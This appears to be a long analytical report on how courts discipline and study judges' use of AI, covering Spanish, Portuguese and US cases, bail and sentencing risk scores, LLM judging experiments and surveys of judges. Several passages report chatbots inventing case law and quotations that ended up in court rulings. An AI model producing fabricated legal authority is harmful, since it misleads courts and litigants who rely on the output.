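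Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary charges within the council, argued that the judge had evaded his judicial function and proposed a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine. The public prosecutor's office thought that no offence had occurred and asked the council to close the case. A majority of the council's disciplinary commission voted to fine the judge €1,000 under Article 418.8 of the law on the judiciary, which makes it a serious offence to reveal information from a case outside the official channels. The commission rejected the suspension because it concluded that the judge had used AI as an aid and had not let it replace him.

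Reports conflict about when the commission fined the judge. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), dated 16 May, describes the proposed suspension and says the commission has yet to decide. But The Portugal Post described the majority decision the next day, and ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports the same fine. A legal forum in El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales* also treats the case as decided. apd.cat was probably describing an earlier stage of the proceedings, and the commission had imposed the fine by 17 May.

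The €1,000 fine was near the bottom of the €501 to €6,000 range that Spanish law allows for a serious offence. The commission fined the judge for leaking case data, not for how he drafted the decision. If he had put the same file into an official tool and accepted the draft just as readily, there would have been no ground for this fine. To discipline him, the council would have had to prove that he had not really reviewed the draft, and Gonzalo Conde failed to persuade the majority of that.

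Data disclosure is much easier to prove than delegation. A file on a company's server is evidence of disclosure, while the quality of a judge's review depends on what the judge was thinking. Disciplinary bodies may therefore continue to punish judges more readily for using an unapproved tool than for failing to think a case through. That would still deter judges from using public chatbots, but many might use approved software in the same way.

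The fine did not settle whether the ruling itself was valid. According to El Derecho, Spain has no specific procedural rule on whether the misuse of AI makes a judgment invalid. Rafael Villafáñez Gallego, a contributor to the forum, observes that the response so far has mainly been sanctions. Even if the judge is punished, a Spanish litigant could therefore still have to argue from general principles that the judgment is invalid.

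Despite its title, the OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling* (2025) describes only the opening of a disciplinary process. Defence lawyers had complained that judges of the Lisbon Court of Appeal, which reviews other judges' decisions, issued a ruling that contained invented laws and precedents and was allegedly written with ChatGPT. The president of Portugal's Supreme Court has since confirmed proceedings for gross negligence, according to The Portugal Post.

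### The withdrawn ruling in New Jersey

The American federal courts handled their best-known case without formal discipline. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. The company's lawyers wrote to him in July, pointing out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not exist. He withdrew the opinion the next day, but lawyers in another shareholder suit had already cited it as authority.

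An appeal would have done little for CorMedix at that point. A refusal to dismiss a lawsuit is not a final judgment, so a defendant must normally go through the rest of the case before appealing. By then the company might have settled, partly because of a ruling that relied on invented quotations. The judge was willing to act on a letter, so the error was corrected in about three weeks, compared with 15 months in Mississippi.

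The letter did not reveal how the errors had arisen. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals and Wingate in October 2025 to ask whether they or their staff had used AI. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. He said his chambers already prohibited this, and that he had since put the oral policy in writing. Both judges acknowledged that their drafts had skipped normal review.

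Neals's experience shows the risk of relying on bans. His rule was stricter than Ohio's or Spain's, but it did not stop the intern. A ban may even make an intern less willing to admit using a chatbot, which leaves the supervising judge with no reason to check the draft more closely. Checking every citation before release would have caught the invented quotations even if no one had admitted using a chatbot. Rule 2.12, on supervision, should therefore probably be read as requiring a review that catches errors even when staff break the rules.

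The federal courts' administrative office distributed its interim guidance at the end of July 2025, about a week after Neals withdrew the opinion. The guidance leaves users to decide whether to disclose their use of AI and encourages individual courts to set their own policies. Because the guidance is advisory, a complaint about a federal judge's use of AI must still rest on the general duties in the judges' code.

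Anyone can file such a complaint under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The chief judge of the regional appeals court reviews it first and may dismiss it if it is "directly related to the merits of a decision". A complaint that a ruling relied on bad law will probably fail, because the proper remedy is an appeal, but one alleging that the judge signed a clerk's draft without reading it has a better chance because it concerns conduct. The chief judge may also close the case if the judge has already corrected the problem, and Neals could point to a withdrawn opinion and a written policy as corrections.

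When a complaint succeeds, the regional judicial council can censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, through impeachment.

### New York's proposed offence

In November 2026, New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill under which issuing an order that contains fabricated legal authority could count as judicial misconduct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate the judge's culpability and whether the fabrication had affected the outcome, and then decide on a sanction. The Queens Daily Eagle describes the bill as aimed at judges who use AI recklessly. Hinchey says it would be the first law of its kind in the country.

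New York's commission can already discipline judges for incompetence or poor supervision, so the state's bill would mainly clarify the consequence of invented citations. The Supreme Court of India did something similar when it called reliance on invented judgments misconduct. The New York bill is more careful in that it would require the commission to examine how blameworthy the judge was. A judge who ignored a clerk's warning about a citation deserves a harsher response than one who missed a single altered quotation among 60 genuine ones.

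Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. After the widely reported cases of 2025, a judge would struggle to deny knowing that chatbots invent cases. It is less clear how that standard would apply to the proposed order in *Shahid*, which a lawyer wrote and the judge signed. The judge may not have known that AI was involved. But signing a party's draft without looking up the cases it cited was risky long before chatbots, and a sensible commission would ask what the judge checked, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote the text.

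The bill as reported has two weaknesses. It covers invented law, which appeals courts can already detect most easily, but not a summary that leaves out a witness. It also has the commission consider whether the fabrication changed the result, which helps measure harm but could draw the commission into retrying the case. It would be simpler for the commission to focus on whether the judge checked the order, and for appeals courts to decide what the result would have been under genuine law.

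Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session. Because New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, she will first have to reintroduce it.

### What discipline adds to appeals

In the assault case, an appeals court would protect a defendant whom the judge had wrongly convicted. A disciplinary body would also protect later defendants, because a judge who asked a chatbot about one witness may do so again. It can act even after an acquittal, a harmless error or a settlement. A losing party can usually file a complaint without paying a lawyer, whereas the tenant who owed $3,000 could not sensibly spend $10,000 on an appeal.

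The tenant has little to gain from complaining, though, because the eviction order stands even if the commission reprimands the judge. Complaints therefore depend on anger or public spirit, and neither is closely related to whether the judge misused AI. Many people complain to disciplinary bodies mainly because they lost, and the bodies dismiss most complaints.

Ethical duties do more good if judges follow them before anyone complains. The hypothetical court described earlier issues 2,000 rulings a year, of which 200 are wrong and 24 are corrected on appeal. Suppose that 60 of the 200 rest on mistakes that a judge would find by checking the sources. If a duty to verify led judges to catch half of those, it would prevent 30 wrong rulings, more than appeals correct. The result depends on how many judges change their habits, which nobody can infer from the existence of a rule, because people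 don't always follow rules, as the case of Neals's intern shows.

A duty to verify can also make appeals more useful. If judges must keep a record of their AI use, as Pennsylvania's board advises, an investigator or another court can examine it when a ruling looks suspicious. Disciplinary proceedings are well suited to examining these records because most American states keep complaints confidential at least until formal charges. An investigator could read a judge's prompts without giving the losing party access to all of the judge's deliberations. In some places, the Chubut high court's view that deliberation is secret may prevent even an investigator from reading the prompts.

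### Self-reporting and rare penalties

Most of the known cases came to light because a judge made a mistake or disclosed the use of AI. The Spanish judge left his prompts in the ruling, and the trial judge in Esquel left in a chatbot's phrase. Lawyers found the invented quotations in Neals's opinion, but they learned about the intern only because Neals told the Senate. An Oklahoma judge admitted issuing citations that AI had invented. A judge who deletes the prompts, checks the citations and says nothing will almost never face an investigation, even if the chatbot decided the case.

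This gives judges little incentive to be honest. Suppose that one secret use in 500 is discovered and leads to a €1,000 fine. The expected fine is €2 per use, far less than an evening saved on drafting is worth. Most judges care more about public embarrassment than the money, but only the few who are caught face either. Judges also have little reason to admit a mistake if the penalty is the same as for hiding it.

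Disciplinary bodies could treat early disclosure as a strong reason for leniency. A judge who finds an invented case in a recent order, tells both sides and corrects it has done what the rules are meant to encourage. Pennsylvania's policy of giving judges credit for following advice is a step in this direction, although it doesn't reward them for disclosing a mistake afterwards. Wingate, who replaced his order without explanation, deserves harsher treatment than Neals, who withdrew his openly, even if their chambers made similar drafting mistakes.

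Random checks would help more than heavier fines alone, which would raise the penalty for getting caught but not the chance of it. A court could have someone look up every citation in one order out of 50 and ask the judge to explain any that do not exist. This would find errors in cases where nobody had complained and give judges a reason to check orders that no one is likely to appeal. It would not reveal much about credibility findings or summaries.

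### Discipline and judicial independence

More monitoring also gives whoever controls it more power over judges. The Mississippi injunction blocked a politically contested law, and Senator Grassley, whose party generally opposes diversity programmes, then asked the judge about his staff's software. Grassley sent similar questions to Neals about a shareholder suit with no obvious political side, which suggests that his main concern was the errors. But a less scrupulous legislator could demand the prompts behind every ruling he disliked.

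Spain's General Council of the Judiciary writes the rules on judges' use of AI, audits the official tools and disciplines judges who use unofficial ones. A draft law would also make its data protection office the regulator of high-risk court AI under the EU AI Act. Keeping these powers inside the judiciary has the advantage of preventing ministers from supervising judges. But parliament elects the council's 20 ordinary members, and the parties have fought over those seats for years, so a judge who had just ruled against the government might reasonably worry that the council would inspect his AI logs.

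Sandra María Piñeiro Vilas, writing in the same bulletin as Montalbán Losada, argues that AI tools can threaten independence too. She proposes protecting a judge's "cognitive independence", meaning the practical ability to form a view, understand the reasons for a tool's recommendation and depart from it. On her account, a rule that makes judges check AI output protects their independence from the software's developers. This is a persuasive reason for the duty to verify, but it doesn't settle who should enforce that duty. An official with an agenda could use a rule about cognitive independence to question the reasoning in any ruling.

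Discipline is safest when the investigator doesn't need to decide whether the judge's ruling was right. People who disagree about a ruling can still agree on whether a cited case exists, whether a confidential file went to an unauthorised company and whether the judge ignored a required check, but not on whether the judge gave a chatbot's opinion too much weight. However, such excessive deference may harm more people than invented citations do, and a disciplinary body that avoided the question would leave it to appeals courts, which usually cannot detect the deference either.

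## Experiments with judges and AI advice

Deference to an AI system is hard to detect in a single ruling, but researchers can measure it across many rulings by showing judges the system's advice in some cases and withholding it in others. They can also give people and AI systems the same case file and compare their decisions.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

People arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, soon appear before a commissioner, a judicial officer who decides whether they may leave on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must first deposit cash. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial at these hearings. In half of them, the commissioner and both sides' lawyers received the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor risk score, and a bail recommendation. In the other half they received neither. The first analysis, *Experimental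 Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), called the trial the first field experiment of its kind.

The score changed some decisions. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that commissioners gave signature bonds to people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime in 45% of hearings with the score and 58% without it. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less.

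These changes did not measurably improve safety. About 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even a much better score would have made little difference.

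They conclude that the score caused no harm, which is true of the outcomes they measured. But some people with high scores had to pay a few hundred dollars that they would otherwise have kept, with no visible benefit to the public.

### Whether the score improved decisions

If bail barely affects behaviour, crime rates are a bad measure of whether commissioners judged people more accurately. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore counted mistakes. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits one.

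Nobody can observe what people on cash bail would have done without it, but randomisation offers a way around this. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 750 would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The researchers can't identify all 750, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both groups. If 560 people get signature bonds and commit no new crime in the group without scores, and 580 do so in the group with scores, the score must have prevented about 20 false positives. In general, the score changes the error rate by ΔFN − ΔTN, and researchers can observe both terms. ΔFN is the change in the share of all people who are released and then offend, and ΔTN is the change in the share who are released and do not.

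In an interim set of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, but it did shift decisions towards its recommendations. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 75.5% when the judge could. This may reflect some automation bias, but the judge still often departed from the recommendation. Where the recommendation was cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond in 57% of cases without the score and 48% of cases with it.

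Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed and, for non-white defendants, more mistakes overall. Whether the judge is preferable depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues found clear support for the judge if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and no support for the score at any ratio they tested. In an earlier version under the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also found that the score alone would have misjudged more people on missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

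These results come from one county, one score and incomplete data, and the published paper presents them mainly as an illustration of the method. The trial's design may also have reduced deference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows advice more readily the more often it appears. If that model is right, a county that supplied the score at every hearing would see more deference than this trial, which supplied it at half of them. Still, the results fit the wider literature, in which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

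### One defendant among many

A modest average effect does little to show whether the score kept a particular defendant from being released. Of every 100 people who scored five in the Dane County trial, about 55 got cash bail when the commissioner saw the score and about 42 when the commissioner did not. If the score never spared anyone in this group cash bail, then 13 of the 55, or about 24%, got it because of the score, but nobody can identify which 13.

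Suppose an appeals court rules that the commissioner should not have used the score. If each defendant must prove that the score changed the outcome, all 55 will probably lose, because in each case it most likely did not. If prosecutors must instead prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the score made no difference, as under *Chapman v. California*, all 55 should win. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more than any refinement of the statistics.

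The trial also casts doubt on the *Loomis* judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Most judges who say this are probably right, but a commissioner could say it just as sincerely even if the score had changed the decision.

### A war-crimes appeal

Language models can both predict behaviour and argue legal questions, so researchers have compared their legal reasoning with that of judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. GPT-4o was a leading model when Posner and Saran began but is now long outdated.

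A tribunal had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supplying an allied army. The legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half of the participants received a real precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction. The other half received one that did require it, which supported reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the description of the defendant. In one version he regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

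GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The effects that Posner and Saran report imply that the three groups upheld the conviction at roughly these rates:

| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
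| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, while the students and GPT-4o treated both men similarly. Precedent shifted the students' decisions by about 32 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 22. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent pointed towards reversal, but this may be due to chance, since only about eight judges saw each version.

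The table supports a weaker claim than Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o is a competent judge who follows the law. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions. This was not necessarily wrong, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding. But Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because the model had learned that most appeals fail. They then asked it to assess, as a legal scholar, whether the trial ruling was correct. It disagreed with the ruling much more often when the precedent favoured reversal. An appeals clerk who asks a chatbot whether to affirm might therefore get a different answer from one who asks whether the ruling is right.

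Other changes to the instructions had effects that a user would have struggled to predict. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it still ignored sympathy, but precedent no longer affected its decisions. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider the consequences of a rule, it reached the same result as before and added policy arguments for it.

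The judges' written reasons did little to explain these results. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it apparently influenced them a good deal. Three of the 31 also voted to reverse after writing reasons that seemed to support affirming, which may reflect the one-hour time limit. GPT-4o did not make this mistake. An appeals court that looks only at a judge's reasons, as the Chubut high court requires, would miss the influence of sympathy on the judge, just as it would miss that of a chatbot.

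### Better judges or better students

Posner and Saran argue against the conclusion that GPT-4o outperformed the judges. They say that the model decided like the students, and that hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to a tidy case file and still be much worse at running a trial or deciding whether a witness is lying. Posner and Saran argue more convincingly that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust. But it is hard to see what injustice the judges were avoiding here, since a defendant's later remorse does not change whether he helped to commit war crimes.

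The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers a single unusual case. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so the model worked from its own summary. Running one model 25 times measures how consistent that model is and is not equivalent to asking 25 judges.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with several newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents. Most again decided more like the students. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which responded to the precedent in the wrong direction at one randomness setting. Some models given the full documents also responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have hidden the cues from GPT-4o, but it had received the agreed facts and the briefs word for word, and these contained the cues.

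### A car accident and a damages cap

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a much more ordinary dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and her pain and suffering are worth $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already put the question to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to answer it.

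Some judges were told to imagine they sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others were told to imagine they sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that standard to mean the law of the state where both people lived.

By that measure, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Both models date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones. Scores for older models varied widely. GPT-4o scored 90%, while GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, whichever rule governed.

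The figure for the judges exaggerates how often they went wrong. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible. Wyoming's rule leaves almost none, and judges followed the law in about 77% of cases there, compared with 45% in South Dakota, if each version of the facts counts equally. Even on Wyoming's simple rule, a sizeable gap remains between the judges and GPT-5.

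Many of the judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied Kansas law, although it was the correct choice for 46%. Some may have thought it unfair to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and South Dakota's standard made it easier to avoid doing so. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, so this is not an eccentric view. But most of the judges did not mention the cap's effect when they explained their decisions. A judge who thinks a rule is unjust should say so, because a higher court can then agree or disagree.

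An AI system that applied the cap every time would be more predictable, and it might be a useful second reader on pure questions of law. But it would also apply a rule even if the rule were unjust. The experiment did not test whether the model would fabricate authority, because the model received every relevant statute and case with the file and did not need to find any law.

### Debt cases that nobody defends

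Courts make many of their mistakes in cases that no higher court reviews. When a defendant fails to respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win without a trial. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Staff at the county's trial court handle up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and they have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

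Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4% of the cases, they found defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and in 32%, the company should have had to amend its papers first. Human reviewers working without AI had let these errors through.

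The 4% figure is based on seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Even at 2%, hundreds of people a year would owe money under judgments that the court should have refused. Hardly any of them will appeal, since they did not take part in the case.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant to help court staff. For each requirement, a language model searches the file for relevant passages and copies them out. Ordinary software confirms that the copied text appears in the file. The model then recommends whether to treat the requirement as met and explains why, with links to the passages. This process gives the model much less opportunity to invent a document, though it can still misread one.

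The researchers tested the AI assistant on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half had the assistant. The researchers compared the students' answers with those of trained research assistants, three of whom had independently reviewed each case.

Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The gains were largest where students had to search documents for a fact.

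| Check | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Fewer errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Date of last payment and filing deadline | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Award no higher than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

### What the assistant caught and missed

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students without AI often flagged papers that were in order, which would waste a court's time but would not harm a defendant. The gain in catching the worst defects was small. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have refused outright, students caught the defect eight times without the assistant and nine times with it. The gain was much larger for inflated awards, where students caught 17 of 18 with AI and 11 without. The researchers' rules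 may have widened some of these differences, because the website marked any check a student did not finish in time as satisfied, which would hurt slower reviewers more.

Students with the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, which is the study's most direct evidence of automation bias. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although the difference could be chance. The students and the assistant seem to have made somewhat different mistakes.

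The assistant runs on GPT-4.1, which did not apply Wyoming's rule in any run of the car accident test. It probably succeeded here more because of its design than because of the model's legal judgment. The design breaks the review into narrow questions and shows a person the evidence. Earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues is consistent with this. Explanations of how a model reasoned can make people trust wrong advice more, while explanations that help them check the evidence can reduce that effect. In another experiment they describe, 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighted passages cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

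That is a useful warning for judges who rely on summaries. It also suggests how developers could meet the EU AI Act's requirement to help users stay alert to automation bias. A link to the exact line of a document would probably help more than a notice telling the judge to be careful.

Checking a whole judgment is harder than checking a date. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Examiners found "cardinal errors" in the written judgments, and one remarked that a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They worried that less experienced lawyers would miss the errors. The models tested are now at least a year old, and current ones may well write better judgments, but fewer errors would also give readers less reason to stay alert.

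### Training judges in Pakistan

Much of this research used students or simulated cases, but an experiment in Pakistan involved judges with real caseloads. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group got AI access and training in how to use the tool, another got AI access and general training on technology and law, and the third got the general training but no AI access. Judges trained to use the tool were more likely to adopt it.

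Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before the experiment.

The training reduced the share of tasks that judges inappropriately delegated to the AI, even though they used it more, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). This supports New York's requirement that court staff take a course before using AI tools. But inappropriate delegation is only a warning sign, because a judge can ask a proper question and accept a wrong answer, or ask an improper one and still decide correctly. Faster rulings aren't necessarily better either, and if judges close more cases at the same error rate, the number of wrong rulings rises.

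Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, said that courts using AI need technical safeguards but should also "encourage the judges not to rely on it too much". That advice has limits. The Los Angeles court made its mistakes without AI, and a clerk with four minutes per case may need to rely on the assistant more.

### From these experiments to a court of appeal

None of these experiments tested how an appeals court reviews an AI-assisted decision. The war-crimes case was an appeal, but a human tribunal had written the ruling. The other studies tested people making or checking a first decision. In an appeal, the losing party tells the court what it thinks went wrong, and several judges usually decide together. Both should help the court recognise errors that somebody has raised.

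Results from students need particular caution. On the same war-crimes file, 91% of students and 40% of judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction when precedent supported it. If the groups can differ that much, a student experiment is a poor guide to how judges exercise discretion. It is probably a better guide to whether someone can find a payment date in a 55-page file, because that question has a right answer and experience matters less. Experienced reviewers might still need the assistant less or, with four minutes per case instead of ten, accept its advice more readily.

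The most promising use of an assistant like the one in Los Angeles on appeal is therefore the narrow task of checking whether the trial record supports each factual statement in a ruling and showing the judge the relevant page. In Esquel, it might have flagged the claim that prosecutors played the video at trial. It could also screen rulings that nobody has appealed, and the Los Angeles audit suggests it would find many errors in them. But trial records often run to thousands of pages, and the assistant would have to detect what a ruling leaves out as well as what it gets wrong.

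The experiments give less support for asking a model how an appeal should be decided. GPT-4o tended to uphold the ruling it was reviewing, and its answers changed when the researchers gave it a different role. Newer models may not have these faults, but a court could check by presenting the same case to a model in several ways before relying on any of its answers.

When a judge sees the AI's advice may also matter. An appeals judge could read the briefs and note a provisional view before opening the tool, the order Judge Padilla said he followed with ChatGPT. In Dane County, commissioners saw the score before they decided, and the Los Angeles assistant showed its recommendations from the start. A trial that randomised the order would show whether deciding first protects a judge's independence or just makes the judge slower to accept a correction.

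## Court records and surveys of judges

In the experiments, researchers supplied the AI advice and watched how people responded, so the results could not show how often judges use AI in ordinary cases or how many of the resulting errors anyone catches. Surveys give a rough estimate of how often judges use AI. Court records are much weaker evidence of how many errors are caught than their large totals suggest.

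### How many federal judges use AI

The best survey so far is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), which covers American federal judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, with each type represented in proportion. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) answered.

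About 62% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only about 22% used one weekly or daily. They preferred products made for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database, while 29% had used ChatGPT.

Reported rates of AI use depend heavily on which judges are asked. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report in which every participating judge used generative AI, but the participants had already been identified as early adopters.

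A random sample avoids that problem, but 390 of the judges sampled didn't reply. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which assumes that the judges who answered resemble those who did not. If none of the judges who didn't reply used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the uncertainty is clearly wider than nine points. The survey could overstate or understate AI use. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, or they may have been less willing because the questionnaire arrived less than two months after Judges Wingate and Neals had to explain their chambers' AI use to the Senate.

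Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey can't show whether appeals courts use the same tools as the trial courts they review. That information is needed to judge how far both might miss the same errors.

### What judges report, and what they may not know

Legal research was the most common use of AI, at 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Of the 110 judges, only two said they used AI to draft orders or other documents filed in cases, two to "make decisions", and five to "inform decisions". Because the sample is small, the true share who draft filed documents with AI could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%, which would be roughly 100 federal judges.

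Some judges gave inconsistent answers even about whether they used AI. About half ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of these had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this was an oversight or that the judges used AI too rarely to think it counted. Some may also not have thought of a feature in a familiar database as AI.

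Judges know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. About 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, 45% said that nobody in chambers used it at all, and several said they did not know. Judge Neals, whose intern used ChatGPT without telling him, could have answered "nobody" in good faith. One judge in the survey wrote that anyone caught using it would probably be dismissed, which gives clerks a reason not to disclose it. Another does not use AI but receives research findings from a spouse who does. If those findings concern pending cases, they raise a question under the rules on outside communications that no policy for chambers staff would cover.

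About a fifth of the judges surveyed formally prohibit AI in chambers, a third permit it and a quarter have no official policy. Some 61% said that court administrators had not offered AI training or that they weren't sure whether it had been offered, and only 17% of district judges had attended any.

The judges' comments are anecdotes, but they help show how errors get through. One judge's law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, which cited 11 cases, ten of them fake. Another judge had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. A third, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at any one time, reported being unlikely to notice an invented case in a brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. If that is typical, trial courts rely on the parties to catch errors almost as much as appeals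 courts do.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of "judicial operators", a term that covers more than judges. Of those surveyed, 44% used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* puts the number of responses at just over 500 from 96 countries, an average of about five per country, which is too few to describe any one court system. The figures are three years old, although the UN Development Programme was still using them in June 2026 to warn of a training gap.

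Public opinion may discourage judges from disclosing that they use AI. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) summarises a study in which people trusted judges who relied only on their own expertise more than judges who used AI. Disclosure may therefore reduce public confidence in a judge somewhat, even if the tool made the ruling more accurate.

### Virginia's recommendations for diversion

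Risk scores are easier to study than chatbots, because a court's files often contain the score, the recommendation and the sentence. Virginia has kept such records for every felony sentence since 1995. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) uses them to study a tool the state introduced in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. The state wanted to identify the quarter of them who posed the least risk. The tool was a checklist that added up points for age, sex, employment, criminal record and a few other factors. If the total fell below a cutoff, the form recommended diversion, which meant probation or at least a lighter sentence.

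Judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, but the recommendation still affected sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, whose risk was nearly the same. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Youth explains many of the departures. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges often spared them incarceration. Using the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about four percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were treating young people as less blameworthy, in line with a long tradition in sentencing. If so, these departures were not mistakes, because the judges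 were considering what the person deserved as well as the risk of reoffending that the tool predicted.

Departures that differ by race are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant who had a high score than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

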